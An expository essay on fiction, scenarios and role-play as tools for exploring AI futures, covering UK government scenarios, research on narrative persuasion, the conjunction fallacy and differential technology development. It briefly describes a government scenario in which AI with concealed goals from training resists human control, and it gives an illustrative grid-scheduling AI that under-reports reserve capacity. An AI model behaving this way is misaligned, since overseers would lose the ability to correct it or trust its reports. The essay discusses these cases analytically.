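# Fiction as a way to explore different futures for artificial intelligence

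## What it means to explore AI's future through fiction

People told stories about artificial intelligence (AI) long before anyone could build it. More recently, researchers, campaigners, military planners and civil servants have begun to write fiction, invent worlds and run games to think about how AI might develop and how societies might absorb it. They use these methods alongside ordinary prediction.

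A forecast might be that AI systems will do at least half of the routine bookkeeping in British accountancy firms by the end of 2030. Fiction could present that future as a scene in which a trainee in Leeds sits down at nine and finds that the firm's AI system closed the monthly books of forty clients overnight and left her six queries. She answers five. The sixth is about a payment she does not understand. The system's explanation is four pages long, and the partner who would once have talked her through it now has sixty clients of his own. She approves the payment. The firm has hired nobody since her, so she has no one to ask at lunch either.

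The forecast about bookkeeping could be checked in January 2031 and found wrong. The story about the trainee can't be tested that way, but it includes two problems that the forecast leaves out, one about liability and another about how anyone will learn the trade.

### Forecasts, scenarios and stories

Writers use the names of these forms loosely. To tell the forms apart, it helps to ask whether a work presents its future as likely, whether it has people in it, and whether events can prove it wrong.

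| Form | What it is | Claims to be likely? | People in it? | Can events refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | A claim about what will happen, usually with a date or a probability | Yes | Rarely | Yes, though a probability fails only over many cases |
| Scenario | A described sequence of future events | Not necessarily | Sometimes | Not as a whole, though a dated detail can fail |
| Worldbuilding | An imagined world in consistent detail (history, institutions, daily life), before or without a plot | No | Yes, as inhabitants | No |
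| Design fiction | A short story or invented object that examines a technology that does not yet exist | No | Usually, as users | No |
| Role-play exercise | A game in which participants take the parts of governments, firms or others and act out a future | No | Yes, live | No |
| Literary story | A narrative that readers value as fiction; it is speculative fiction if its world differs from ours in some stated way | No | Yes | No |

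Real works mix the forms. *AI 2027*, a dated narrative from 2025 whose authors also meant it as a forecast, is a well-known case.

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) is a clear example of scenarios without plot or characters. The office, which advises the UK government, describes five futures for 2030. They range from Slow Burn, in which progress slows after 2028 and AI disrupts less than people expected, to Take-Off, in which the leading systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The method is closer to filling in a grid than to storytelling. The office developed its first set in 2023 with more than 70 experts. It chose five large uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes, which yields 32 combinations. It then removed incoherent combinations until 13 remained, and experts voted for the final five. The narratives were drafted only after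 the vote. The 2026 edition uses the same approach with six uncertainties, each on a scale from 1 to 5.

The office gives no likelihoods for its five scenarios. It also leaves out any action by the UK government, because it wants officials to test their own policies against each future. The scenarios describe people only as groups. In Slow Burn, many young people come to depend on AI companions and populist parties campaign against the technology, but no individual is named or shown in daily life. Events can't refute the set, because the office expects the real future to combine elements of all five. Readers therefore have to judge the scenarios by whether they are coherent and whether policies improve after being tested against them, and the second is much harder to establish than whether a predicted date was right.

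Design fiction works on a smaller scale, often with one product and a few users. *Let's Talk Futures* (Sanchez, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews how researchers in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, deal with the future. It describes design fiction as storytelling that puts a hypothetical technology into a detailed social setting. It distinguishes this from speculative design, which explores "what if" questions and accepts improbable futures if they yield some insight. The paper also criticizes work on the far future for often lacking a transition account, an explanation of how people got from the present to the imagined future. Many novels lack one too, though novelists may not have set out to provide it.

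Role-play exercises have no scripted ending. In wargames, the military ancestor of the form, participants take opposing roles and strategies emerge from the clash between them. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) compares role-play with novels and films, books by experts, opinion surveys, extrapolation from data, workshops and video games. Most of the chapter's references date from 2018 or earlier, so it is best read as a picture of the field at that time. Avin rates fiction as "overly abundant" and realistic role-play as scarce, and he knew of no participatory exercise on the long-term future of AI. That finding led to Intelligence Rising, a role-play about AI futures that Avin and two colleagues described in 2020. According to Avin, a session depends heavily on the facilitator and the participants' expertise, and gaps in the players' knowledge can derail it.

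The footnoted thriller is an odder hybrid. In 2015 Peter W. Singer and August Cole published *Ghost Fleet*, a novel about a near-future war with China, with notes that tie its main technological guesses to published research. They call the approach "useful fiction", or FICINT, for fictional intelligence, and they want readers to experience what the research implies as well as know it. The notes only partly change the answer to the third question, because a reader can check whether a weapon exists or a laboratory is working on it, but not whether the war would happen as the novel describes.

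In *Science fiction for hire?*, Marshall, Jennings and Anderton (2023) place *Ghost Fleet* in a wider practice they call creative futurism, which means using a novelist's skills to write about the future within limits set by some outside purpose. They argue that these limits produce a restrained, rational tone, close attention to machinery, and characters who exist mainly to move the plot. One reviewer found that *Ghost Fleet* lacked passion, but *Science fiction for hire?* treats this as a feature of the form, since its purpose doesn't require deeper characters. One compromise is to divide the work, as in *AI 2041*, where the novelist Chen Qiufan wrote the stories and the technology executive Kai-Fu Lee wrote essays on the technology behind each one.

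They also worry about who pays for the fiction. France's Defence Innovation Agency has employed a team of science fiction writers, whose work is classified, to imagine threats. Commissioned work of this kind can pay better than ordinary publishing, and the writer may then feel some pressure to persuade readers of the client's view, which is not usually among the pressures on a literary novelist.

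### What can vary along a path

All these forms can describe a path, which here means one possible course of AI development: which systems people build, in what order, how fast, who builds them, and how society takes them in. The six uncertainties in the Government Office for Science's scenarios make a serviceable inventory of what can differ between one path and another:

- capability, or how fast AI improves and in which kinds of work it matches or passes people;
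- distribution, or how many firms and countries build the most advanced systems, and who can get access to them;
- security, which covers alignment (making a system's goals and conduct match what people intend or value), human control, and misuse by criminals or hostile states;
- adoption, or how widely people use AI and how much they let it do unsupervised;
- labour displacement, or whether AI mostly assists workers or mostly replaces them;
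- global cooperation, or how far countries agree on rules and how far they race.

Capability gets most of the attention, but it does not determine the other five factors. Slow Burn and Open Frontier both score 1 out of 5 for capability, yet they describe very different worlds. In Slow Burn, defenders generally keep up with attackers, and businesses use AI cautiously. In Open Frontier, systems that anyone can download have nearly caught up with proprietary ones, many countries compete at the front, and attackers generally outpace defenders. The six factors are not fully independent, however. The scenarios generally assume that more capable AI is used more, though the office concedes that law, cost or distrust could break that link.

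None of the six directly covers order, meaning which technology arrives before which. Much of the later writing on AI paths relies on an older idea about order. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom began from a pessimistic premise: if a technology is feasible and commercially valuable, probably nobody can prevent its development. Bans are imperfectly enforced, which may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach could be fatal if the technology is a self-replicating machine that can live in the wild. He argued that people can affect the rate at which technologies develop and perhaps the sequence. He therefore proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, above all those that reduce the dangers of others.

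His main example was nanotechnology, meaning devices that build things atom by atom. The aim is to have defence systems in place before offensive capabilities reach many independent powers, because once many parties share a technology it is extremely hard to stop it from spreading further. Either order can end with both inventions, but if the weapon comes first, there is a period with no defence against it. In biology, the same reasoning favours developing vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. A development that helps attack and defence equally is roughly neutral for security.

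Bostrom also listed superintelligence, AI that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, among the technologies to speed up. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) suspects that few people would make that choice today. This suggests that it is hard to tell the protective technologies from the others.

### The stories readers already carry

Readers come to a new story about AI with expectations formed by earlier ones. In 2017 and 2018, more than 150 experts, from computer scientists to literary scholars, discussed existing portrayals of AI in four workshops. The resulting Royal Society report, *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), starts with the *Iliad*, in which the smith god Hephaestus has golden attendants with minds and voices. It goes on to Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot"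 and in which the robots destroy their masters, and to the *Terminator* films, which began in 1984. Many British news outlets used the image of the Terminator when they covered AI safety. Picturing AI this way is more common in the West. The Royal Society's announcement of the report, *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), contrasted the Terminator with Doraemon, a robot cat from Japanese fiction, where intelligent machines are more often friends or tools.

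*Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), by Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal of Cambridge, surveys 300 fictional and nonfictional works and identifies four hopes for AI, each paired with a fear. People hope that AI will give them much longer lives, but fear losing their identity in the process. They hope to be freed from work, but fear becoming redundant. They hope for machines that satisfy every desire, but fear that humans will then no longer need each other. They hope for power over others, but fear that the AI that gives them this power will turn on them. Whether a story shows the hope or the fear depends on whether humans control the AI.

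Cave, Coughlan and Dihal then put all eight ideas to 1,078 people in the UK for *Scary Robots* (2019). Of these, 55% had come across the idea of AI making humans redundant and 44% the idea of AI becoming more powerful than us. Only two of the eight ideas, easier lives and longer lives, aroused more excitement than concern. Asked how they would describe AI to a friend, a quarter of the 622 people who answered mentioned robots. The figures are now out of date, since they come from before ChatGPT brought an AI system to hundreds of millions of people. They also don't show that films cause the fears. Only 14 respondents mentioned fiction in their descriptions, which the researchers thought too few to support a conclusion.

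The Royal Society's workshops produced some mundane explanations for why gloomy stories dominate. Stories need conflict, and a perfect world in which nothing goes wrong is dull. Studios finance films that resemble earlier successes, and editors short of time use the images they have to hand. Avin adds that films need physical characters, which favours androids over the software and networks that make up most real AI, and that audiences and critics rarely hold storytellers to account for misleading them about the future. He points out that experts who try to predict AI have done poorly too. He borrows the biologist Drew Endy's phrase "the half pipe of doom" to describe how attention goes to the two extremes, utopia and catastrophe, and almost none goes to the possibilities between them.

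Several organisations want better stories about AI. The Royal Society argued that false fears draw public debate towards humanoid robots and away from less dramatic problems such as biased automated decisions, while false hopes inflate a bubble that damages trust when it bursts. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, reached a similar view out of irritation with press coverage. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, its futures director, Emilia Javorsky, recalls that every early article about the institute's work on AI risk had a Terminator in it. The institute has since sponsored contests for worldbuilders and scriptwriters, arguing that people must imagine a danger to prevent it and a good outcome to steer towards it.

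The Royal Society's case rests on the judgement of workshop participants and on comparisons with nuclear power, genetically modified crops and climate change, with little measurement. Some of those participants also thought that fear had helped nuclear power by pushing engineers to build safety into their working culture. The report's 2018 premise that much of what AI stories dwell on is decades, if not centuries, away is now dated. Eight years later, British officials are meant to plan against the Government Office for Science's Take-Off scenario, which is similar to the uprising Cave and Dihal describe but without the robots. In the scenario, AI systems that picked up concealed goals during training resist human control and hold significant power over critical systems by 2030.

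## How a story makes a possible future understandable

A writer who sets a scene in 2030, like the one with the trainee in Leeds, has to decide who is in the room and what they do next. Much of what fiction contributes comes from working out these details, and the writer benefits from doing so before anyone else reads the story.

### What the writer has to work out

The sentence "If the AI system misbehaves, its operators can switch it off" leaves out practical details that a writer has to supply when turning it into a plot. In one such story, the system schedules power stations for a regional electricity network, and an engineer notices one night that it has begun to under-report the reserve capacity. She decides to switch it off. To describe what happens next, the writer has to work out who can authorise a shutdown at 2:10 in the morning and what will run the network at 2:15. The licence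 for the old scheduling software lapsed in the spring, and three of the four people who could once do the job by hand have retired. A network operator who had believed the original sentence might want to renew the licence after reading the story.

Ed Finn, who founded the Center for Science and the Imagination at Arizona State University in 2012, calls this quality "speculative specificity". In *Step Into the Free and Infinite Laboratory of the Mind*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, he lists questions that are easy to skip while an invention is only a concept, such as who will own it, who will pay for it and maintain it, whether it needs plugging in, and what happens if someone drops toast into it. He repeats an old maxim of science fiction writers that a good story should foresee the traffic jam as well as the car. But a novelist can cover a missing step with a lucky coincidence,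 which readers may accept, so plotting exposes gaps mainly to writers who want to find them.

Following a character through a day brings out small losses that people stop noticing. An assessment of AI monitoring for old people who live alone might list fewer undetected falls, cheaper care and some loss of privacy. A story about the same system might show a widower of 84 who wakes at five and lies still until seven, because the system reports night-time movement to his daughter and she worries. He says good morning to the kitchen speaker because the system treats silence before nine as a sign of low mood. He no longer gets the good pan down from the top shelf. Nothing goes wrong and the log shows another day without incident, but he has rearranged his life around the sensors, a change the assessment would list only as "some loss of privacy".

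The choice of viewpoint shows who gains and who loses. Suppose that nearly all the banks in a country use the same AI model to decide small business loans, and total lending rises by a tenth. A baker who applies on Sunday evening and gets the money on Monday would call this a success. A florist might apply to eleven banks and be refused by each within a minute. In the past, eleven loan officers would each have made their own judgment, and one might have said yes. The lending total doesn't show that applicants can no longer get a second opinion, but a writer who follows the florist would almost certainly notice.

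Finn argues that stories help readers by combining anticipation with empathy. People think better about the future, he says, when they can also feel it through characters who live with an innovation's benefits and harms. He bases this on years of commissioning stories and running workshops, but offers no measurements. A story's viewpoint can also hide some of an innovation's effects, because readers who follow one character may never think about how it affects other people.

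A branching plot works rather like a controlled comparison. For example, an AI company might discover, a week before launching a new model, that the model can break into the control software of water utilities. In one version of the story, the directors warn the utilities and delay the launch for ninety days. In the other, they launch on time because a rival is about to launch too. Everything before that decision is the same in both versions, so if a town loses its water in only one, the reader knows which decision the author holds responsible. Unlike a researcher running an experiment, the author chooses both results, so the comparison is evidence of what the author believes. It is still useful because readers can dispute specific points, such as whether the utilities could have repaired their software in ninety days.

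### What stories do to their readers

Psychologists call absorption in a story "narrative transportation." *Characterizing donation behavior from psychophysiological indices of narrative experience* describes it as a mixture of attention to the story, the ability to imagine its world, and strong feelings for its characters, especially empathy. Melanie Green and Timothy Brock published the standard questionnaire for measuring it in 2000, along with experiments. In one of the stories they used, a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. Readers who were more absorbed in a story agreed more with the beliefs it implied and noticed fewer false notes in it. Labelling the story as fact or fiction generally made no difference. The usual explanation is that people argue back when they know someone is trying to persuade them, and that absorbed readers have little attention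 left for arguing.

Later researchers have used meta-analysis to combine the results of many such experiments into overall estimates. *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) combined 77 randomised comparisons with 24,380 participants, all on film, television or radio. In 63 of these, the control group received no message or an unrelated one. *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) instead compared stories with leaflets, lectures and other non-narrative messages on the same subject. It covered 14 studies that measured effects both immediately and between a day and six months later. About half of these used printed stories.

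| Comparison | Source | Average effect, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story against no message or an unrelated one | Rahmani and colleagues | 0.24 | 0.14 to 0.33 |
| The same, beliefs only | Rahmani and colleagues | 0.32 | 0.08 to 0.55 |
| The same, laboratory experiments | Rahmani and colleagues | 0.32 | 0.19 to 0.46 |
| The same, field experiments | Rahmani and colleagues | 0.11 | −0.08 to 0.30 |
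| Story against a non-narrative message, immediately | Oschatz and Marker | 0.14 | 0.05 to 0.24 |
| The same, later | Oschatz and Marker | 0.16 | 0.06 to 0.26 |
| The same, beliefs only, immediately | Oschatz and Marker | 0.02 | −0.12 to 0.17 |

An effect of 0.24 is modest. It would move a typical person from the middle of the control group to about its 59th percentile. The effect is half as large outside the laboratory, where people are free to stop watching. Productions made purely as entertainment moved people about as much as those designed to teach, so a thriller about a murderous computer may persuade viewers even if its director intended no message. Effects were only slightly smaller after a delay, but in studies that followed the same people over time, they nearly always declined.

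The advantage over plain information is smaller still, and for beliefs it may not exist. Rahmani and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in their 14 comparisons of this kind. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*, a meta-analysis of work on health communication, found that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more on what people intended to do. Ma and Nan (2025), in *The persuasive effects of narratives*, reviewed 30 earlier reviews and concluded that stories persuade better overall, but that the evidence is mixed when they are compared with statistics. So a writer who wants readers to know how probable an AI future is should probably give them the number, though a story may work better for getting them to do something about it.

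Absorption explains less of this than the theory predicted. Oschatz and Marker found that it accounted for very little of the stories' immediate advantage and none of the later one, though they had few studies to go on. Single experiments can give the theory more support. In *Empowering Stories*, people read a favourable or unfavourable review before reading a story, and absorption partly explained how the favourable review affected their beliefs about how much they control their own lives. According to *Effects of Narrative Transportation on Persuasion*, another meta-analysis, the strongest influences include how familiar the reader is with the topic, which is a problem for anyone writing about AI for people who know little about it.

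Most of these trials deal with health or prejudice, and hardly any concern technology. The closest to imagined futures are three 2018 experiments by Calvert Jones and Celia Paris, listed in the appendix to *The Persuasive Effects of Narrative Entertainment*. Jones and Paris assigned 973 Americans either to watch material from *The Hunger Games* or *Divergent*, films about rebellion against future tyrannies, or to a comparison group. Some comparison groups watched nothing, one watched a *Fast and the Furious* film, and another watched real news footage of political conflict in Thailand. The people who watched the dystopian films became more willing to justify radical political action, including violence, even though they presumably didn't take the films as predictions.

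This research is also hard to use in defence of fiction about AI because it doesn't measure how well people understood anything. The experimenters measured how far people's views moved towards the story's, so someone persuaded by a false story counts as a success.

### What people take from stories about AI

Earlier research on the influence of science fiction had mostly asked whether it makes people afraid. In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) suspected that a person could dismiss *The Matrix* as a prediction and still have no other picture of a future with AI. They interviewed 60 undergraduates in Budapest, none of them studying science or engineering, half in 2021–22, before ChatGPT's release, and half in 2024–25, after it. They asked each student to imagine a bad and a good long-term future with AI and robots, however unlikely, and asked separately what the student expected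 to happen.

Students easily imagined bad futures. One simply answered "Like the Matrix!", and about a third of the sample used film titles as shorthand in this way. Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction unprompted, including seven of the eight who said that it had not influenced them. One student said *Terminator* had influenced him even though he had never seen it. The students' good futures were much less detailed. They mentioned better healthcare, smart homes and robots that wash the dishes, and most of these futures resembled the present with less housework. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the "AI futures imagination gap". Because the students were willing to imagine good futures, Vicsek and Pinter attribute the gap to a lack of ready-made stories about them.

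Science fiction influenced the students' expectations less. Two thought it highly realistic and six thought it entirely unrealistic. Most of the rest thought it exaggerated a real problem, and many thought the dramatic version was one or two centuries away. A few became more favourable to AI because they found the films so relentlessly negative. The students in the second group also relied less on films, because they had used ChatGPT or something like it. This fits with older British research cited by Vicsek and Pinter, in which focus group members used fiction more to illustrate what they meant than as a source of facts.

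Interviews with 60 students in one city can't show that films caused the gap. One of the students pointed out that there is less to tell when nothing goes wrong, so people might describe good futures briefly whatever they had watched. The distinction between imagining and expecting is still useful because it explains how stories can matter to people who don't believe them. Vicsek and Pinter add that people may instead dismiss a genuine concern about AI because it sounds like the plot of a film.

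In *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024), Jo Lindsay Walton doubts that science fiction can help the public think well about AI, and asks whether it might be an especially bad place to do so. Scholars of the genre commonly hold that it lets a wide public examine AI, test its fears and receive warnings. But most science fiction authors still pursue the last century's questions, such as whether a machine can feel, love or rebel. The AI that companies build is closer to applied statistics on an enormous scale, and many of its harms have no human equivalent. A robot character cannot represent a data centre's electricity use or a biased scoring system that nobody can explain. A story that asks for sympathy with a machine may even draw attention away from the people it is used on.

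Walton's examples are more persuasive than the general claim. In Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, a scientist wants to open the "black box" of an artificial girl's mind, a phrase from real debates about AI systems whose decisions even experts struggle to interpret. But Klara narrates the book and constantly explains herself. In Jeff Hewitt's story "The Big Four vs. ORWELL", a language model stores the full text of everything its makers gave it. Real models generally don't store their training texts whole, but many people think they do, and the story confirms their mistake. Walton compares the genre to a charming, semi-retired expert who hasn't kept up with the field but corrects younger colleagues who have. The name for this condition is DARK, short for "Disinformative Anticipatory-Residual Knowledge".

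The argument rests on one critic's reading of selected stories, with no evidence about what readers took from them. Walton also allows for exceptions, including Ken Liu, Nancy Kress and Chen Qiufan, and expected in 2024 that chatbots might change the genre quickly. The theme of machines that escape control also seems less dated since the British government's Take-Off scenario. But the point about Hewitt's story counts against Finn, because specific detail exposes a missing step only if the writer knows how the thing described works. Finn's own research with colleagues adds to the difficulty. They surveyed AI in contemporary science fiction and found that the stories were often vague about who owned or controlled the systems, one of the questions that storytellers supposedly cannot avoid.

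### Ten likely steps, one unlikely story

Suppose that a story about AI has ten steps. A company launches an AI doctor, an insurer requires patients to consult it first, a third of family practices close, and so on to the ending. Suppose also that each step is 80% likely given that all the earlier ones have happened, which is generous for claims about the 2030s. The chance that the whole story comes true is 0.8 multiplied by itself ten times:

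0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107, or about 11%.

For a ten-step story to have an even chance of coming true, each step would have to be about 93% likely. Adding an eleventh step lowers that chance unless the step is certain. Yet a reader may well find the longer story more believable, because the extra step explains something that had seemed abrupt.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated the error in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They described an invented woman called Linda, who was 31, had studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and had joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second option can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it. Tversky and Kahneman called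 this the conjunction fallacy. People judge how probable an option is by how well it fits Linda, and the added detail makes the second option fit her better.

Professional forecasters made the same mistake about world events. At a congress in Istanbul in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of analysts how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that Russia would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. Any year with both events also includes the suspension, so the two together can't be more likely than the suspension alone. Yet the second group gave the combination an average probability of 0.47%, more than three times the 0.14% that the first group gave the suspension alone. The invasion provided a cause that made the break in relations easy to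 imagine.

People commit the conjunction fallacy less often when asked for counts instead of percentages. When Tversky and Kahneman asked about the results of a health survey in percentages, 65% of respondents committed the fallacy, compared with 25% when they asked how many men out of 100 fitted each description. Readers can do something similar with a scenario by picturing a hundred versions of 2035 and estimating how many include all ten steps.

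A story with an 11% chance of coming true can have an ending with a 60% chance, because other events could lead to the same ending. Family practices might close because of an AI doctor, a shortage of staff, a change in tax law or several of these together, and the probability that they close is the total over every route to that ending. Readers make a mistake when they judge the ending only by the route in the story. They may accept it because the story was vivid, or reject it because one step was implausible.

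Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, applied this kind of reasoning to films in his 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. When he brought up advanced AI, he wrote, people often responded with *Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. They treated the films more like historical cases than prophecies, drawing lessons from them as if the events had happened. But a screenwriter chooses events because they make a good film. A forecaster who has no idea whether a machine would resent its makers can say so, or spread the probability over several answers, while a storyteller has to choose one. That answer then becomes an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little even when they know it is arbitrary. The students in Budapest who expected a milder *Terminator* seem to have started from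 the film and adjusted in this way.

Green and Brock's experiments suggest why the error is hard to catch while reading. To catch it, a reader would have to stop at each step of the story and ask how likely it was, but absorbed readers notice fewer false notes.

### Using a story to find questions

Yudkowsky objects to treating a story as evidence, but people can still use one to find questions they ought to ask, then look for the answers elsewhere. The power station story almost certainly won't happen as told, but it still raises the good question of who could run the network without the AI system. The operator can answer that by checking its licence agreement and staff list.

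Finn similarly calls science fiction exploratory rather than predictive, and he admits that its misses vastly outnumber its hits. *Star Trek* had something like the mobile phone but largely missed disinformation and spam, so it did rather badly by the maxim about cars and traffic jams. Finn admires it for its ideals instead. Finn's better example is Ryan Calo, a legal scholar who responded to a story by Paolo Bacigalupi that Finn's centre had commissioned. Calo said the story led him to a connection in robotics law that he had never thought of. That connection doesn't depend on the plot being likely. One scholar's remark is weak evidence that this happens often, and a single story can also draw attention away from questions it doesn't raise. Finn's advice to work with two or three futures at a time partly guards against that narrowing of attention.

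Questions about how people will behave are harder to settle because nobody has used the technology yet. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon, 2025) proposes turning the thought experiments of science fiction into real ones. Researchers put present-day participants into a simulated future, vary one feature of it at random, and measure what people think and do. The simplest simulation is a paragraph of text. More elaborate versions use virtual reality or a mock app, such as one that claims to pass on an AI chocolatier's recommendations. Some researchers have had a hidden person play the machine. In one study, participants took orders from a robot boss that moved its neck and blinked by itself while experimenters watched through cameras and chose its replies. Simulated Mars missions, whose crews live in purpose-built habitats, are among the most expensive versions.

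The three men developed the idea from their work on self-driving cars. In 2016 they used short written scenarios about unavoidable crashes and found that people wanted cars to save as many lives as possible, but preferred to buy one that protected its passengers. Their later online experiment, the Moral Machine, collected more than 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare. About a decade ago, long before most of the public had dealt with a software agent, other researchers had people play cooperation games with them. The players cooperated less with a benevolent machine than with a human, because they thought it acceptable to exploit a machine. A novelist could have invented either result, or its opposite, and readers could not have known which was true.

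Researchers could turn the story of the trainee in Leeds who approved a payment she did not understand into an experiment of this kind. They could give trainee accountants a mock AI system and a batch of payments, one of them fraudulent. They could vary whether the system's explanation ran to a paragraph or four pages, and whether a senior colleague was free to talk. Comparing the share of trainees who approved the fraudulent payment under each condition would measure effects that are only assumed in the story.

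Rahwan and colleagues acknowledge several problems. Participants may not behave as real users would, since people predict their own feelings badly even in familiar situations. If the description is sparse, they may also fill it in from science fiction they know. The researchers may imagine the wrong technology. Twenty years ago, for example, surveys asked how people felt about nanotechnology that would enhance their minds, but the field developed in a different direction. Society may also change in the meantime, as it did when the COVID-19 pandemic made care robots more acceptable. More realistic simulations address only the first problem, and perhaps not very much. *Present, empathetic, and persuaded*, a meta-analysis of stories in more and less immersive settings, found that immersion gave people a strong sense of being there but increased empathy and persuasion only a little.

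For these reasons, Rahwan and colleagues advise experimenters to stay close to the present by studying technologies that exist at least as small prototypes, effects that appear during an experiment, and changes of moderate size. Their example of an unsuitable subject is Ada Palmer's novel *Too Like the Lightning*, in which supersonic flying cars have led to the end of the nation state. They want researchers to study AI in limited applications such as self-driving cars or medical triage, because a participant can't act out a civilisation that has changed in every respect at once. They also worry that policymakers will focus on the numbers and forget how uncertain those numbers are. Experiments within these limits can't cover most of the path to a possible future. A laboratory could test whether the trainee catches the bad payment on a given morning, but it can't run the ten years in which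 her firm, and then every other firm, stops hiring trainees.

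## The argument that imagining futures helps steer technology

During the ten years in which accountancy firms stop hiring trainees, somebody could still do something about it. A professional body could require firms to keep a minimum number of training places, or an AI company could sell a system that teaches trainees as it works. Many people who write or commission fiction about AI hope that it will lead to decisions like these, and to larger ones about which technologies to speed up or slow down. For that to happen, five things have to be true:

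1. People can influence the order in which technologies arrive, and how fast.
2. People fund and regulate by choosing among the futures they can picture.
3. The AI futures they now picture are few and mostly bad.
4. Fiction can add others and show how they differ.
5. The additions are good enough, often enough, to justify the effort and the risk of misleading people.

### Whether anyone can change the order

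The usual objection to the first premise is that, under commercial pressure, a government that bans a profitable technology may only ensure that somebody else builds it first. Bostrom accepted much of this, so he hoped to change the order in which technologies arrive more than to ban them.

Nielsen thinks Bostrom gave up on bans too easily. He writes that the locks on his house wouldn't stop a determined burglar, but he is still better off with them. His main example is nuclear power. Public opposition plausibly stopped or delayed some types of nuclear technology that could have made a lot of money, though it didn't end nuclear power altogether. The opposition raised the cost of development until companies stopped trying, so legislators didn't need to ban the technology. Someone might reply that a technology nobody can afford to develop has no great commercial potential, so the objection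 to bans still holds. Nielsen answers that commercial potential then depends partly on public feeling, which people can change. He leaves open whether the delay was good for humanity.

Sometimes one company controls a step that everyone else needs. ASML has a near monopoly on the machines that print the most advanced computer chips, and in 2018 the United States pressed it to restrict sales to China. The restrictions were still in place in 2024. People in the industry told Nielsen that ASML's lead is enormous, and he guesses that a rival might need well over a decade to match it.

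Commercial interests can also shift in favour of regulation, as they did with CFCs, a case Nielsen describes in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology* (2024). Early refrigerators used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people, so manufacturers switched to CFCs. For decades, nobody understood that CFCs were damaging the ozone layer. Du Pont, the largest producer, supported a ban it might well have fought, because it had begun looking for substitutes more than ten years earlier and stood to profit from selling them. Every member of the United Nations eventually ratified the treaty that phased CFCs out.

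These cases support a modest version of the first premise. People have delayed some profitable technologies and replaced at least one. But no government expected CFCs to give it military dominance, and the chip restrictions slow one country more than the technology itself. People could more plausibly shift the arrival of particular AI systems by a few years than hold back the whole field. The argument needs only the smaller claim, because getting a defence two years sooner is useful even if nobody can stop the weapon it protects against.

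### Choosing from what people can picture

Nielsen's best evidence for the second premise is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can quickly learn to do nearly all intellectual tasks at least about as well as an intelligent person. At certain parties in San Francisco, he writes, you can meet hundreds of people who talk about AGI constantly, start companies to build it and arrange their lives around it, even though it didn't exist when he was writing in 2024. He calls such imagined future objects "hyper-entities". If someone describes one clearly enough, many people can work towards it together. Aircraft, lasers, the contraceptive pill and international law all began this way. Nielsen believes that if as many talented people believed as firmly in cryonics (preserving bodies at very low temperatures for later revival), the field would progress dramatically faster.

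This evidence is skewed because successful ideas are easier to remember. Nielsen's list of hyper-entities includes world government and the space elevator, which people have imagined for generations without getting much closer to either. Alan Turing described thinking machines in 1950, but the tens of billions of dollars for AGI came some seventy years later, when AI systems had begun to do impressive things. Investors may have needed the idea of AGI, but they also seem to have needed to see what AI could do.

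In *The Unimagined Good* (2026), Nielsen makes a similar case about morality. He contrasts choosing among existing options, as a donor does when comparing charities, with adding a new one. For example, in 379 the bishop Gregory of Nyssa preached the first known outright condemnation of slavery. Almost everyone ignored him, and about 1,200 years passed before others rediscovered the idea. A more recent example is giving a kidney to a stranger. Joyce Roush, an American nurse, did this in 1999, and after the publicity more than 50 people phoned the hospital to volunteer. Several thousand people worldwide have now donated a kidney to a stranger.

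But doctors had considered such donations since the late 1950s. A 1971 paper reported that people viewed the idea as "impulsive, suspect, and repugnant". At first the recipient's immune system would have rejected a stranger's kidney, and for years afterwards the operation usually meant breaking one of the donor's ribs. Roush volunteered after hearing about an easier procedure. The idea had been around for about forty years before it became attractive enough for many people to choose it.

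None of these people needed fiction, either. Gregory preached a sermon, and Roush donated a kidney. Zell Kravinsky, a businessman who donated one in 2003, had read in a newspaper that about one kidney donor in 4,000 dies. He reasoned that refusing to donate would mean valuing his own life at 4,000 times a stranger's. The second premise is therefore a reason to value imagination in general, and a novelist has to compete with preachers, scientists and the first people to do something new.

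Picturing a good outcome also helps with planning, according to *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* (2026), which surveys hopeful writing about AI. A planner who knows what outcome she wants can use backcasting, which means working backwards from that outcome to the institutions and decisions it would require. Wanting only to avoid catastrophe leaves her with a vast number of possible directions and no way to choose between them.

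### Which futures are missing

Rudolf Laine and Florence Hinder argue in *Positive visions for AI* (2024) that hopes for AI have shrunk as the technology has come closer. The founders of the AI safety movement once discussed colonising the universe. Since then, those who expect human extinction have concentrated on preventing it, policy specialists have avoided anything that might make them look odd, and researchers have turned to practical experiments. Laine and Hinder are not much more impressed by the "e/acc" movement, which wants technology to advance as fast as possible, because its imagined futures seem to stop at successful AI start-ups.

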